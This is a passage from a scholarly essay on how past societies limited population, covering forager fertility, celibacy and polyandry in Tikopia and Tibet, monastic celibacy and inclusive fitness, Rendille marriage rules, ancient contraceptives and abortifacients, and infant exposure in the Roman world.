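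Child deaths could also explain much of the slow growth. In *Human uniqueness?*, Davison and Gurven (2021) compared small-scale societies and found that infant mortality and fertility explained most of the differences in how fast they grew. They think high and variable child mortality probably regulated human numbers in the past. Infanticide may have contributed to this mortality, but so did disease and hunger, and a life table doesn't separate deaths by cause.

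### Settlement and farming

Human populations grew faster after people took up farming. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* reports an estimate from cemetery remains that women in the Levant went from 4.5 births to 10. Ten births is above the average for any population in Gurven and Davison's sample, so the estimate may be too high. Settled !Kung women had shorter birth intervals than mobile ones, so some increase is plausible.

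Comparisons of living populations show a smaller difference in fertility between foragers and farmers. Bentley, Jasienska and Goldberg (1993), in *Is the Fertility of Agriculturalists Higher Than That of Nonagriculturalists?*, found averages of 5.6 births per woman among 12 foraging groups, 5.4 among 14 groups who practised shifting cultivation and 6.6 among 31 groups of intensive farmers. An earlier survey by Campbell and Wood had found no significant difference. Bentley and colleagues attributed that result partly to errors in the survey's data, such as counting some populations twice and including foragers who had moved to reservations. But they agreed with Campbell and Wood that the groups' fertility ranges overlapped too much to predict a group's fertility from how it got its food.

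Page, Ringen and colleagues (2024), in *Women's subsistence strategies predict fertility across cultures, but context matters*, argue that labels such as "forager" and "farmer" hide too much variation. They collected data on 10,250 women in 27 societies and found that individual women's activities predicted fertility, while these labels did not. A woman whose share of work spent farming was one standard deviation above her society's average had about 0.33 more births. The same increase in foraging was associated with 0.35 fewer births, although the evidence for this was weaker. Wage work and schooling, which were associated with lower fertility, may have hidden the effect of farming in comparisons between societies.

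None of these studies shows whether the additional births led to more surviving children. Page, Viguier and colleagues tested this among the Agta in *Reproductive trade-offs in extant hunter-gatherers suggest adaptive mechanism for the Neolithic expansion* (2016). Some Agta live in permanent camps and grow some food, while others move often and forage more. Blood tests on 345 people showed more viral and worm infections in settled camps, where more children also died. Settled mothers still had more surviving children, because their additional births more than made up for the deaths.

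*Demography of grandmothering* (2025) gives total fertility rates of 7.7 for settled Agta mothers and 6.6 for mobile ones. At these rates, settled mothers could lose a larger share of their children and still have more survivors. If 65 percent of a mobile mother's children survived, she would have about 4.3 surviving children, and a settled mother would have more than that if at least 56 percent of hers survived.

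The Agta result is a clear case of worse health accompanying higher reproductive success. It does not show that mobile mothers were deliberately limiting births, since they may have had less food to spare for pregnancy and breastfeeding, or no access to good land. Healthier women may also have been more likely to settle, which would exaggerate the advantage of settling. But if the comparison is sound, a mobile mother who could have settled would have had fewer surviving children by staying mobile, whatever her reasons.

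Long-term population growth remained puzzlingly slow after farming began. *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* describes a theory that early farming populations grew by 1 to 2 percent a year until rising mortality caught up with their higher fertility. World population grew by an average of only 0.072 percent a year between 7,000 and 500 years ago, even though farmers could produce far more food from the same land than foragers could.

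### What slow growth shows about deliberate control

Slow population growth is not evidence that people acted against their genetic fitness. In a population of constant size, women average about two surviving children each, whether couples limit their families for the good of the group or raise as many children as they can and lose the others to hunger, disease and violence. Lack's birds each raise the largest brood they can feed, and their numbers also stay roughly constant over the long run.

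The Ache, Hadza and Sámi grew by 1 to 3 percent a year whenever conditions allowed, which should not have happened if they had effective customs for keeping their numbers constant. Contact with states and settlers could have weakened such customs, so this growth does not rule them out in earlier times. But it makes it hard to believe that foragers generally limited their fertility for the good of the group.

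It remains quite possible that foragers deliberately limited their families on a smaller scale. About one fewer birth per woman would have slowed growth considerably, and some mothers probably spaced births or killed newborns to protect older children. If more of those older children survived as a result, these mothers may have slowed the group's growth while leaving as many descendants as they could.

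## Rules that kept some people from marrying in Tikopia and Tibet

A rule that keeps some people single can slow population growth even if married couples have as many children as they can. On Tikopia, a small island in the south-west Pacific, families expected some younger brothers never to marry. On the Tibetan plateau, brothers often shared one wife, and parents sent some sons to monasteries. In both places, these practices mainly reduced the fitness of younger sons and of women left without husbands, while they might increase the fitness of an older brother or the parents. Researchers therefore have to work out the effect on fitness separately for each member of the family.

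### Tikopia and its orchards

The anthropologist Raymond Firth lived on Tikopia in 1928 and 1929 and described its people in *We, the Tikopia* (1936). About 1,270 people lived there, roughly 300 per square kilometre. They lived on garden crops, tree crops and fish. The island of Anuta is 112 kilometres away, according to the Solomon Islands Historical Encyclopaedia's *Tikopia Island*. In a bad year, people could not bring in food or easily leave.

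Firth described several ways the Tikopia limited their population. The eldest brother normally married, and the family expected some of the younger ones to stay single. These bachelors could have lovers but were supposed to withdraw before ejaculation, and married men who had enough children also withdrew. An unmarried woman who became pregnant might try to abort by pressing hot stones against her belly. If a couple could not feed another child, the father could decide against rearing it, and the midwife smothered the newborn by turning its face down. Young men also put to sea in canoes, some hoping to reach other islands and some out of shame or grief, and few survived.

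The Tikopia told Firth that small families prevented conflict. If a man had many children but few orchards, his children would steal from other people's orchards, and if the stealing went on, people would kill one another. The chiefs agreed, and at a yearly ceremony a speaker urged men to practise withdrawal.

The rules on Tikopia are much closer to deliberate population control than anything known from the !Kung or the Hadza. But Lack's argument about birds could explain most of this, because a household with more children than its orchards could feed went hungry first. Theft passed some of the shortage on to neighbours, which gave them a reason to disapprove of large families and perhaps to punish them.

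The unmarried brother is harder to explain, unless his share of the orchards was too small to feed a family of his own. Firth's account establishes the custom and the reasons people gave for it, but not how many nephews and nieces survived because an uncle stayed single.

### What the censuses of 1929 and 1952 showed

Firth took a census in 1929 and a second in 1952 with another anthropologist, James Spillius. They and the demographer W. D. Borrie analysed both censuses in *The Population of Tikopia, 1929 and 1952* (1957). The population had grown 38 percent in 23 years, or 1.4 percent a year, to about 1,750. With 28 years to a generation, this rate means that couples had about three surviving children each, while two would have kept the population level.

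Firth thought the missions had helped cause the increase. Mission teachers condemned abortion, infanticide and sex outside marriage, and pressed couples to marry when the woman became pregnant. A younger brother could no longer openly keep a lover and stay single, so more younger brothers became husbands and fathers.

The timing fits this explanation, but missions had influenced the island before the 1929 census. Mission teachers opened a school in 1901–1902 and made real progress from 1907. Death rates may also have changed between the two counts, and the old practices may not have ended by 1952. *Charts of Births, Abortions, Infanticide, Pregnancies* (Spillius 1953) lists these events for the year to 13 March 1953, with the mother's name, the child's sex and notes on unusual circumstances. That year included a famine after a tropical cyclone.

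If the missions caused the growth, Tikopian families had been raising fewer children than they could, at least in the short run. One generation of growth does not show that the old rules had lowered fitness over the long run, because the extra children might have starved or failed to find land. Many Tikopia later moved to settlements elsewhere in the Solomon Islands. Emigration gave the children of large families somewhere to live, so restraint became a greater sacrifice than it had been while the island was closed.

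### How Tibetan brothers share a wife

In fraternal polyandry, two or more brothers marry the same woman and live with her in one household. The anthropologist Melvyn Goldstein, who studied Tibetans in north-west Nepal, describes the arrangement in *When Brothers Share a Wife* (1987). The wife is expected to show all the brothers equal affection. In one family he describes, the brothers were 25, 22 and 15 and their bride was 23. A wife may find a husband as young as 15 immature, or she may favour him. Trade and herding take men away from home for long periods, which makes it easier for the brothers to take turns with her.

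The custom keeps the family's land and animals together. If every couple had three sons who divided the estate equally, each great-grandson would farm one twenty-seventh of the original land. If the brothers in each generation instead marry one woman, the family has a single set of heirs and the estate stays whole. The brothers can also divide the work, with one farming, one herding and one trading. According to Goldstein, families choose polyandry to keep their property and live better, not to limit the population.

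Goldstein (1976), in *Fraternal Polyandry and Fertility in a High Himalayan Valley in Northwest Nepal*, rejected a simpler explanation for Tibetan polyandry, a shortage of women. The anthropologist George Murdock had suggested in 1949 that female infanticide might sometimes create such a shortage, and the Toda of India practised both polyandry and female infanticide, according to a Pearson anthropology textbook. But Tibetans had no pattern of killing girls, and Goldstein's 1974 census of Limi, a high valley in Nepal, showed a surplus of unmarried women. About 31 percent of women aged 20 to 49 had no husband.

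Unmarried Limi women averaged 0.7 children, compared with 3.3 for married women. Overall, Limi women had about 2.5 children each, a quarter fewer than if all of them had married and had as many children as the wives did. The loss was much greater for a woman who would have liked to marry but did not. Her work might have helped her brothers' households, but whether that made up for the children she did not have is unknown.

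It is also uncertain whether polyandry slowed the growth of Tibet's total population. Childs (2003) notes that estimates of the Tibetan population for the late nineteenth century and the first half of the twentieth range from 1 million to 15.4 million. Researchers cannot measure polyandry's effect on growth from estimates that vary this widely.

### Whether the brothers lose descendants

Beall and Goldstein (1981), in *Tibetan Fraternal Polyandry*, tested whether brothers raise their inclusive fitness by sharing a wife. In the Tibetan population they studied in Nepal, children of polyandrous marriages died more often than children of monogamous ones. A man in a polyandrous marriage was also less likely to pass on his genes, even counting those he shared with his brothers' children. Beall and Goldstein concluded that these men seemed to make a substantial reproductive sacrifice.

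If two full brothers share one wife and are equally likely to father each child, they do as well as they would in separate marriages only if she rears twice as many children as each separate wife would. A second husband does not double a wife's fertility, and nobody has reported that wives with two husbands rear twice as many children.

But the monogamous men in such a comparison may have had enough land to marry alone. A younger son who didn't share a wife with his brother might have had only half a small estate, or no land at all. John and Stamati Crook, in *Tibetan Polyandry: Problems of Adaptation and Fitness* (1988), took a more favourable view of the custom from their work in Ladakh, in the Indian Himalaya. Farmland there is scarce and depends on irrigation, so dividing an estate can leave the next generation too poor to raise many children, a loss that a count of one generation's children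 would not show.

A man's answer also depends on his place among the brothers and on what he could get elsewhere. The table gives an invented example with two full brothers. Each brother's score is the number of his own surviving children plus half the number of his brother's, because a full brother's child carries, on average, half as many of his genes as his own child.

| Arrangement | Older brother's children | Younger brother's children | Parents' grandchildren | Older brother's score | Younger brother's score |
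|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They share a wife | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| The younger leaves without land | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.25 | 2.0 |
| They divide the estate | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

In this example, the younger brother does best by dividing the estate. The older does best by sharing a wife, because he fathers most of the children and keeps his brother's labour. Their parents have four grandchildren either way, although they might prefer sharing if it leaves those grandchildren with more land. If the younger brother cannot claim a share of the estate, he does better by staying than by leaving. Polyandry can therefore give a man higher fitness than his other options and still leave him with fewer descendants than a monogamous neighbour.

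Brothers from polyandrous families are also less closely related than ordinary full brothers, since they may have different fathers. If two brothers share each wife in every generation and father equal numbers of children, relatedness between brothers settles at the value that solves

r = ¼ + ¼ × (½ + ½r)

The shared mother contributes 1/4 to the brothers' relatedness, and the fathers, who are either the same man or brothers, contribute the rest. The total is 3/7, or about 0.43, instead of 0.5, so a nephew counts for a little less. The real value depends on who fathered whom, which is often unknown. According to the Pearson textbook, some polyandrous Tibetans don't try to link children to a particular brother and treat all the children alike.

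Haddix (2001), in *Leaving your wife and your brothers*, studied the breakup of polyandrous marriages in Tibetan communities of north-western Nepal. Considered separately, the amount of wealth and the number of brothers were each related to the chance that a marriage would divide, but both mattered less once she controlled for other factors. The type of wealth, and how widely a household spread it among different economic activities, also affected stability. These results show that brothers' choices follow their economic circumstances, but not whether the men who left had more surviving children than those who stayed.

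*The Return of Polyandry* (Fjeld, 2022) describes how polyandry became more common in the Panam valley in Tibet from the 1980s, although Chinese law prohibited plural marriage and officials had expected the custom to disappear. Collective farming was ending in those years, and families again had land of their own to keep together. Ordinary concern for property and for the children's future could produce polyandry wherever dividing land is ruinous, without an evolved instinct for it.

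### How many nephews make up for a celibate brother

A monk gives up more than a man who shares a wife, because he should have no children at all. His celibacy can still raise his inclusive fitness if it satisfies Hamilton's rule, r × b > c, where c is the number of children the monk forgoes, b is the number of extra children his brothers have as a result, and r is his relatedness to his brothers, which is one half for full brothers.

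In a hypothetical case, a man who would have had two surviving children if he had married becomes a monk instead, and his one married brother receives all the benefit. The rule is different for the brother and for the parents, because each is related differently to the same children.

| Person | Relatedness to the monk's lost children | Relatedness to the brother's extra children | Extra children needed to break even |
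|---|---|---|---|
| The monk | ½ | ¼ | 4 |
| His parents | ¼ | ¼ | 2 |
| His married brother | ¼ | ½ | 1 |

If the married brother rears three extra children, he and his parents gain and the monk loses. The biologist Robert Trivers called such differences of interest parent–offspring conflict and suggested in 1974 that parents might encourage celibacy in some children for this reason. The monk loses less if he was unlikely to marry anyway. A landless younger son who would have had only half a child on average breaks even if his brother has one extra.

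### Families with a monk in Gansu

In *Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits* (2022), Micheletti, Ge and colleagues looked for such benefits among Amdo Tibetans, who farm and herd yaks and sheep in Gansu, in western China. In 2017 the researchers surveyed 530 households in 21 villages. The households reported on 3,378 dead people and 3,591 living people, including 268 living monks but only five living nuns. Until recently, parents there often sent a son to a monastery when he was between seven and ten. Eldest sons usually inherited the household and seldom became monks.

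Parents in Tibetan communities give various reasons for sending a son to become a monk. Some want religious merit, or a lama has told them to send a sick son if he recovers. Others say that the boy is interested in monks, that they cannot afford to raise him, or that they want to keep the land and herd undivided. Only the last two reasons are about resources, but sending a son for religious reasons could also keep the family's property undivided.

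Among 934 men born between 1961 and 2000, those with a monk brother had 1.75 times as many children as those whose brothers were all laymen, and about as many as men with no brothers. This suggests that a monk helped his brother mainly by not competing for the family's property. If he had also brought gifts or useful connections, his brother should have had more children than an only son. Women with a monk brother had no more children than other women with brothers. The wives of monks' brothers had their first child at an average age of 20.9, compared with 23.4 for other women, according to a 2023 correction by Micheletti and colleagues.

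Grandchildren are a better measure of the parents' genetic interest, because the count reflects the children the monk did not have. Among 2,269 men with at least one child, those with a monk son had 15% more grandchildren than the rest. Micheletti and colleagues took this as evidence that sending a son to the monastery raised a father's reproductive success.

von Pein, Harper and Zietsch (2023), in *No evidence that religious celibacy confers inclusive fitness benefits*, argued that the comparison was unfair. Eldest sons rarely became monks, so a man with one son was very unlikely to have a monk, yet the analysis included many such men. They also pointed out that 1.75 is less than two. In a family with two sons, a layman with 1.75 times the usual number of children does not replace two brothers who each have the usual number.

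In their 2023 reply, *Studying human culture with small datasets and evolutionary models*, Micheletti, Ge and colleagues repeated the grandfather analysis on men with at least two sons. The 140 men with a monk son had about 14 percent more grandchildren than the 96 without one, but the difference was not statistically significant. The sample was small, and the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 14 percent fewer grandchildren to 51 percent more. Only 236 of the 1,195 fathers with a son had two or more, an oddly low number that may mean the family trees left out some children.

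Micheletti and colleagues also answered the objection about doubling. Younger brothers who were not monks had 0.45 children on average, compared with 1.08 for firstborn men, so parents gave up less than half of their expected grandchildren when a younger son entered the monastery. Firstborn men with only one younger brother had 1.59 times as many children if that brother was a monk.

These figures allow a rough test of Hamilton's rule. A firstborn man with 1.08 children would have about 0.64 more if his younger brother were a monk. The younger brother would otherwise have had 0.45 children, so the parents gain grandchildren. Under the rule, a brother's child counts half as much as one's own, so the extra 0.64 is worth only 0.32 to the monk, and he loses. But the youngest men in the sample were only about 17, and many younger brothers had not yet had all their children. If they went on to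 average more than 0.64, the parents would lose too. The parents would also lose if the firstborn's true advantage were at the lower end of its confidence interval.

Two other problems are harder to fix with the existing data. The government had limited families to three children since the late 1980s, which may have hidden larger effects. And nobody recorded how rich a family was when it chose to make a son a monk. Micheletti and colleagues adjusted for the number of yaks the household owned in 2017, but a family that was already rich when it made the choice might have been more willing to give up a son's labour and more able to marry off his brother early.

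Monks may help their relatives in other ways. *Having a monk in the family and all-cause mortality* reports that older Amdo Tibetans with a monk in the household were less likely to die over seven years of follow-up. This result does not show whether their families had more descendants.

### A model of who decides

Micheletti and colleagues also built a mathematical model of when selection would favour sending boys into celibacy. In the first version, celibacy only removes a man from the competition to marry and have children. Selection never favours celibacy in this version, whoever makes the decision, because the place he gives up may go to any man in the area, not just his brother. The benefit is spread too thinly, as it was for restraint that helped a whole band of foragers.

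In the second version, having celibate brothers also makes a man more likely to win one of the places, so celibacy can spread. If the parents decide whether a son becomes celibate, selection favours more celibacy whenever the married sons benefit more than the celibate son loses. If the boy decides, the benefit must be greater still. How much greater depends on how far men move before they marry, since a man who stays may compete with his own relatives. Parents therefore favour more celibacy than their sons do at every level of benefit.

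The model also explains why only a minority become monks. The marginal loss from celibacy is 1 ÷ (1 − x), where x is the share of men who are already celibate. It rises from 1.1 when a tenth of men are celibate to 1.7 when four-tenths are, because each remaining man has fewer rivals and so more to lose. A monk brother also gives a man less of an advantage when most of his rivals have one too. The share of monks should stop rising where the benefit and the loss are equal.

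Von Pein and colleagues accept this condition but say that the Gansu data do not meet it. The finding that monks help their brothers shows a benefit, but the model requires that benefit to exceed the loss. They also object that the model treats celibacy as genetically inherited, whereas families learn it from their culture. Micheletti and colleagues reply that the model counts gains and losses and does not describe how the custom spreads. It applies to a learned custom if parents can adopt or reject the custom and tend to choose what brings a net gain.

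They add that parents should have more grandchildren by making a son a monk only while the custom is spreading. Once the share of monks stabilizes, families with and without a monk should average the same number of grandchildren. This is correct in the model, but it makes the theory harder to test, because the theory would fit whether families with a monk had more grandchildren or the same number. Clearly fewer grandchildren would count against the theory, but the existing sample is too small to detect such a loss reliably.

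The evidence is stronger on who decides that a boy will become a monk. A seven-year-old does not fully choose lifelong celibacy, and a monk who leaves as an adult may face ostracism. If the practice raises the fitness of his parents and elder brothers but lowers his own, it can persist because they control whether he marries.

### Where religious celibacy is found

If competition between siblings encourages celibacy, celibacy should be most common where families own property that loses value when heirs divide it. Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace (2026), in *Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices*, looked for this pattern in descriptions of 352 societies, 51 of which had some form of lifelong religious celibacy. It was more common in monogamous societies than in those where men had several wives, and probably more common where people inherited land. Monks tended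 to be found where the groom's family made payments at marriage, and nuns where the bride's family did, as expected if parents were saving the expense of a wedding. The evidence was fairly good for monks but weak for nuns.

Religion also made a large difference. Buddhist and Christian societies were more likely than others to have monks or nuns, and many African societies with large marriage payments had neither. Šaffa and colleagues suggest that land in much of Africa was seldom scarce and that herds could grow back after being divided. They counted a society as having no celibacy if ethnographers did not mention any, so they may have missed some cases. Their survey supports the idea that property shapes celibacy, but it compares whole societies and does not count anyone's descendants, so it does not show whether families with a monk or nun had more grandchildren.

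### Rendille daughters and taboos on sex after birth

The Rendille, camel herders in northern Kenya, delayed the marriages of some daughters. Rendille men belong to age-sets, groups that pass through life stages together. Daughters of men in every third age-set, known as *sepaade*, could not marry until all their brothers had married. Eric Roth examined the effects in *A Reexamination of Rendille Population Regulation* (1993). The *sepaade* married much later than other women and had fewer children as a result. According to Rendille tradition, the rule was made because women were needed to herd camels during a period of war, not to limit the population.

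The rule reduced births less in the whole population than among these women. If a third of women lose ten of their 25 childbearing years and births are evenly spaced, total births fall by about 13 percent. A *sepaade* daughter's work with the camels may have helped her brothers to marry and feed their children, so the rule could have increased her parents' genetic fitness while reducing her own, as in the monk's family. To show this, researchers would need to compare the number of surviving children her brothers had with the number for similar men whose sisters had married early. The Rendille gave up the rule in the late 1990s.

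Taboos on sex after a birth limit fertility within marriage. Among the Yoruba of Nigeria, couples traditionally abstained for two or three years, and many people believed that semen would spoil the mother's milk. The taboo delays the next conception only if it lasts longer than the infertility caused by breastfeeding. If a woman is infertile for 18 months after a birth, a 12-month taboo doesn't lengthen her birth interval, but a 30-month taboo adds a year to it.

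Whether that extra year was worth a lost birth depends, as it did for the !Kung, on how much longer spacing improves child survival. Husbands and wives may also have had different interests. A man with two wives could have a child with one while abstaining with the other, so a long taboo reduced his number of children less than it reduced a monogamous man's.

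## Drugs to prevent or end pregnancy, and exposure of infants, in Greece and Rome

Unlike two years of abstinence after a birth, an effective drug would have let a couple avoid a child without giving up sex. If Greek and Roman women had such drugs, people could separate sex from reproduction some two thousand years before the contraceptive pill. Ancient authors describe many drugs to prevent or end pregnancy. They also describe exposure, the abandonment of newborns, who might die or be picked up by others. Most of these authors wrote for a small, rich elite whose family lives differed from those of the peasants around them.

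### Riddle's case for effective plant drugs

The historian John Riddle argued in *Contraception and Abortion from the Ancient World to the Renaissance* (1992) that ancient women widely used plants that prevented or ended pregnancy. One of his main sources is Soranus of Ephesus, a physician who wrote a treatise on gynaecology in Rome a little after AD 100. Flemming explains in *Fertility control in ancient Rome* (2020) that Soranus distinguished contraceptives from abortifacients, drugs that end a pregnancy. Some physicians refused to give abortifacients at all. Soranus agreed with those who gave them when a birth would be dangerous, but not to women who wanted to hide adultery or keep their looks. He preferred contraceptives because he thought them safer.

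Riddle compared such prescriptions with modern laboratory tests. According to a favourable review, *Riddle, Contraception and Abortion* (Bryn Mawr Classical Review, 1993), of the plants Soranus listed as contraceptives, nearly all those that scientists have since tested worked. The most famous contraceptive plant, silphium, grew near Cyrene, a Greek city in what is now Libya, and probably died out in antiquity. Nobody can test silphium itself, but a compound from a related plant prevented almost all pregnancies in rats, even when given up to three days after mating.

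In an interview, Naked Capitalism's *Abortion drugs fundamental to ancient economies argues historian* (2022), Riddle points out that Cyrene put silphium on its coins for three centuries and that Pliny valued it at its weight in silver. He is sure that demand for birth control explains the price, but the coins and the price are evidence only that silphium was valuable. Riddle says he found no reference to it as a food, yet it appears as a seasoning in the Roman cookery book *Apicius*. Tales of Times Forgotten's *No, the Ancient Romans Didn’t Overharvest Silphium to Extinction* (2020) notes that the historians Gary Ferngren and Helen King have criticised many of Riddle's claims as unsubstantiated.

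Other readers found him convincing. *Old Wives' Tales* (New York Review of Books, 1993) argued that ancient people could have learned by painful experience which methods failed. That would have been difficult, because a nursing mother may be infertile for 18 months after a birth, and a useless contraceptive would seem to work throughout that time. Many early pregnancies also end on their own, which would make a useless abortifacient look effective.

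### From laboratory animals to birth rates

Historians often cannot tell which modern species an ancient plant name refers to. Even when they can, researchers may have given the plant to animals in a different way than ancient women used it. Flemming gives the example of pomegranate rind. Eating large amounts of it lowered the fertility of rats by almost 30 percent, but Soranus recommended it in pessaries, so the result may not apply to his patients. Flemming still thinks some of his prescriptions probably reduced fertility somewhat.

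Some of Soranus's other advice may have made pregnancy more likely. He believed that women conceive most easily as a period is ending, and told those who did not want a child to avoid sex then. Couples who followed this rule would have had more of their sex in the middle of the cycle, when most women ovulate. He also warned that the drugs women swallowed could damage the body. A woman who died from an abortifacient could have no more children, and any she already had would grow up without her, so even an effective drug could have lowered her reproductive success.

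A weak contraceptive has very little effect on the number of births. Suppose a birth interval consists of nine months of pregnancy, 18 months of infertility while nursing and an average wait of three months to conceive. If a drug prevents a share *e* of conceptions, then

interval in months = 9 + 18 + 3 ÷ (1 − e)

| Conceptions prevented | Average wait to conceive (months) | Birth interval (months) | Births in 20 years |
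|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 30 | 8.0 |
| 30% | 4.3 | 31.3 | 7.7 |
| 50% | 6 | 33 | 7.3 |
| 75% | 12 | 39 | 6.2 |
| 90% | 30 | 57 | 4.2 |

A drug that prevented half of all conceptions would reduce births by less than a tenth, even if every woman used it all the time. Abortion, like infanticide, is an inefficient way to have fewer children. Ending a pregnancy at three months delays a woman's next birth by only about seven months, so she would need about four abortions to have one fewer child. Ancient drugs could therefore have helped a woman through a dangerous year without much affecting family size.

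Riddle thought these drugs had affected birth rates. Caldwell (2004), in *Fertility control in the classical world*, reports that Riddle read marks on women's pelvic bones as evidence of a total fertility rate as low as 3.3, and that other scholars have strongly attacked this method. The figure is also hard to reconcile with ancient death rates. ACOUP's *Collections* (2025), on peasant life, uses child mortality of about 55 percent for the Roman world. At that rate, a woman with 3.3 births would have had about 1.5 surviving children on average. The population would then have fallen by at least a quarter every generation, and nothing suggests it declined that fast.

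### Devereux's survey of 400 societies

Women far from the Mediterranean also tried to end pregnancies. In *A study of abortion in primitive societies*, the anthropologist George Devereux (1955) collected reports from 400 preindustrial societies and concluded that abortion was "an absolutely universal phenomenon", and that nobody could imagine a society in which no woman ever felt driven to it. *Did the Akan resort to abortion in pre-colonial Ghana?* objects that a woman's urge to abort is not evidence that she did.

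The survey is good evidence that women in very different societies wanted to end some pregnancies and had methods they believed in, like the hot stones of Tikopia. These societies probably did not all learn this from one source, so prehistoric foragers probably tried to end pregnancies too. But most preindustrial societies that ethnographers have described farmed or herded, and the foragers among them had often been in contact with outsiders for a long time.

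The survey also cannot show how common abortion was or how it affected fitness, for the same reasons that Daly and Wilson's survey cannot show these things for infanticide. Abortion is even harder to study this way, because an ethnographer can record a remedy without learning whether the women who used it miscarried.

### What births in Roman Egypt reveal about stopping

For Egypt, historians can look for the effects of birth control in census records. Its Roman governors took a census every fourteen years, and about 300 household returns from the first three centuries AD survive, naming some 1,100 people. In *The Demography of Roman Egypt* (1994), Roger Bagnall and Bruce Frier worked out how old women were when they gave birth by subtracting children's ages from their mothers'.

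Couples who want a certain number of children usually have them early and then stop. Their births therefore fall steeply once the wife is in her thirties, while those of other couples decline slowly until she approaches menopause. The demographers Ansley Coale and James Trussell expressed the difference in a formula:

births per year at age a = M × n(a) × e^(m × v(a))

Here n(a) is the usual rate at each age under natural fertility, and M raises or lowers it equally at every age. The term v(a) is zero for women in their early twenties and becomes more negative with age, so a larger m means more couples stop having children. The table applies the formula to three invented populations. Women in the last two have the same number of children.

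| Age of wife | Births a year per 100 wives, no control | Wider spacing (M = 0.64, m = 0) | Stopping (M = 1, m = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 46 | 29 | 46 |
| 25–29 | 43 | 27 | 33 |
| 30–34 | 40 | 25 | 20 |
| 35–39 | 32 | 21 | 11 |
| 40–44 | 17 | 11 | 4 |
| 45–49 | 2 | 2 | Under 1 |
| Births per wife | 9.0 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

Frier (1994) argued in *Natural Fertility and Family Limitation in Roman Marriage* that the Egyptian curve has the shape of natural fertility. Caldwell reports that Frier and Bagnall estimated a total fertility rate of about 6.0 and found no extra drop among older wives. Because the returns list only children whom parents kept, the curve would also have fallen steeply if couples had regularly exposed babies after reaching a desired number, even though the wives were still giving birth.

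This test cannot detect spacing, because spacing lowers births at every age and keeps the curve's shape. It would miss an Egyptian woman who used a drug to delay her next pregnancy and later had another child. But the overall level of births can be explained without drugs. Bagnall and Frier estimated that wives had 70 percent as many births as Hutterite wives in North America, who have the highest fertility on record. Long breastfeeding and abstinence after a birth could account for the difference. For all women, married or not, the figure was 48.5 percent. If nearly all births took place within marriage, women lost about 31 percent of their potential births because they were widowed, divorced or not yet married. Husbands were seven to ten years older than their wives, and fewer than 40 percent of women still had a husband at fifty.

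The historian Walter Scheidel thinks that Bagnall and Frier underestimated the flaws in the returns and may have read many of their patterns into the data. The returns cover 1,100 people of all ages, including few wives over 35, so if a modest number of couples stopped having children early, it could have gone unnoticed. Still, the data count against the idea that most couples deliberately kept their families small with effective drugs.

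### How common was exposure?

Harris (1994), in *Child-Exposure in the Roman Empire*, argued that exposure was widespread in many parts of the empire and that exposed babies very often died. Parents exposed large numbers of children whose health and legitimacy nobody doubted. Disapproval of the practice grew slowly. In 313 the emperor Constantine allowed parents to sell infants, which made exposure somewhat less necessary, and a law probably dating from 374 prohibited exposure.

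Rich and poor parents had different reasons for exposing babies. Flemming thinks that poor married couples mostly did so in a crisis, such as a failed harvest, and sometimes hoped to recover the babies later. Like foragers' killing of newborns in bad years, this could have raised fitness if an older child would otherwise have gone hungry. The philosopher Musonius Rufus attacked rich parents who refused to rear later children so that the older ones would inherit more. Some cases followed the end of a marriage. In an agreement from 8 BC, a pregnant widow gave up her claims on her husband's estate and in return was allowed to expose the baby and remarry.

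Parents may also have exposed more girls than boys. In a letter from Egypt written in 1 BC, a man told his pregnant wife to keep a boy but expose a girl. In *Missing Females in Roman Egypt*, Bagnall (1997) found 62 boys and only 33 girls under fifteen among free people in the towns. The villages had 57 girls and 42 boys, probably because parents hid sons from the tax collector. Some of the missing town girls could have died from poor feeding rather than exposure. Flemming cites the historian Judith Evans Grubbs, who considers the case for widespread exposure of girls hugely overblown.

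Egypt may be a poor guide to exposure elsewhere. The ancient writers Diodorus and Strabo reported that Egyptians reared all their children, and Harris thinks Strabo may well have had a good source. If they were right, the missing town girls came largely from families who followed Greek customs, and parents in Italy may have exposed more babies than the Egyptian curve suggests. Egyptian parents could still have differed in how they treated newborns even if, as Bagnall thinks, Egypt was an ordinary Mediterranean province in most demographic respects.

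### Foundlings and slavery

Someone who picked up an exposed baby usually raised it as a slave. Bagnall describes a contract from the Egyptian village of Kellis, dated 362, in which a couple sold a girl whom they had found on the ground and the wife had nursed. The price was two gold coins, enough to support a small family for a year. Other foundlings went to professional nurses. Book and Sword's *Child Abandonment in Greek and Roman Egypt* (2021) cites evidence that a substantial share of the babies in surviving nursing contracts came from rubbish heaps, and that the people who took them in meant to raise them as slaves.

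The census returns also suggest that some foundlings were enslaved. They list 68 female slaves and 34 male, whereas births to slave women should have produced roughly equal numbers. More than half of the surplus of females arose because owners freed men by about thirty but kept women while they could bear children. Even among slaves of thirty and under, females outnumbered males by more than three to two. Bagnall infers that some of the missing free girls had become slaves, although a few unusual households could have distorted such small numbers.

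Exposing a baby reduced its mother's fitness less than killing it if strangers might rescue and raise it. If a baby had a 45 percent chance of growing up at home and a 20 percent chance of growing up with strangers after exposure, its mother would lose 0.45 of an expected survivor by killing it but only 0.25 by exposing it. A smaller gain to her other children would then make up for the loss. A rescued child raised as a slave might have fewer children than a free person, which would increase the loss, but owners had reason to want slave women to bear children. A rescuer who nursed the baby herself delayed her own next conception, while the mother could soon conceive again.

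Nobody knows what share of exposed babies survived. The historian John Boswell argued in *The Kindness of Strangers* (1988) that strangers usually rescued them. Harris objects that many ancient texts associate exposure with dreadful deaths, and that Christian writers would not have equated it with killing if most babies had lived. But enough foundlings grew up to cause legal disputes. Under Roman law, a freeborn child remained free even if a stranger raised it as a slave. In AD 111 Pliny the Younger, then a provincial governor, asked the emperor Trajan about such people, and Trajan replied that they did not have to buy back their freedom.

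### The infant burials at Ashkelon and in Roman Britain

Archaeologists recovered the bones of nearly 100 babies, possible victims of infanticide, from a late Roman sewer at Ashkelon, on the coast of Israel. According to *Identification of infanticide in archaeological sites*, all were newborns. Their teeth lacked the line that forms soon after birth, which suggests that they died within a day or two of birth. An epidemic or a massacre would have killed older children too, so people probably used the sewer to dispose of unwanted babies.

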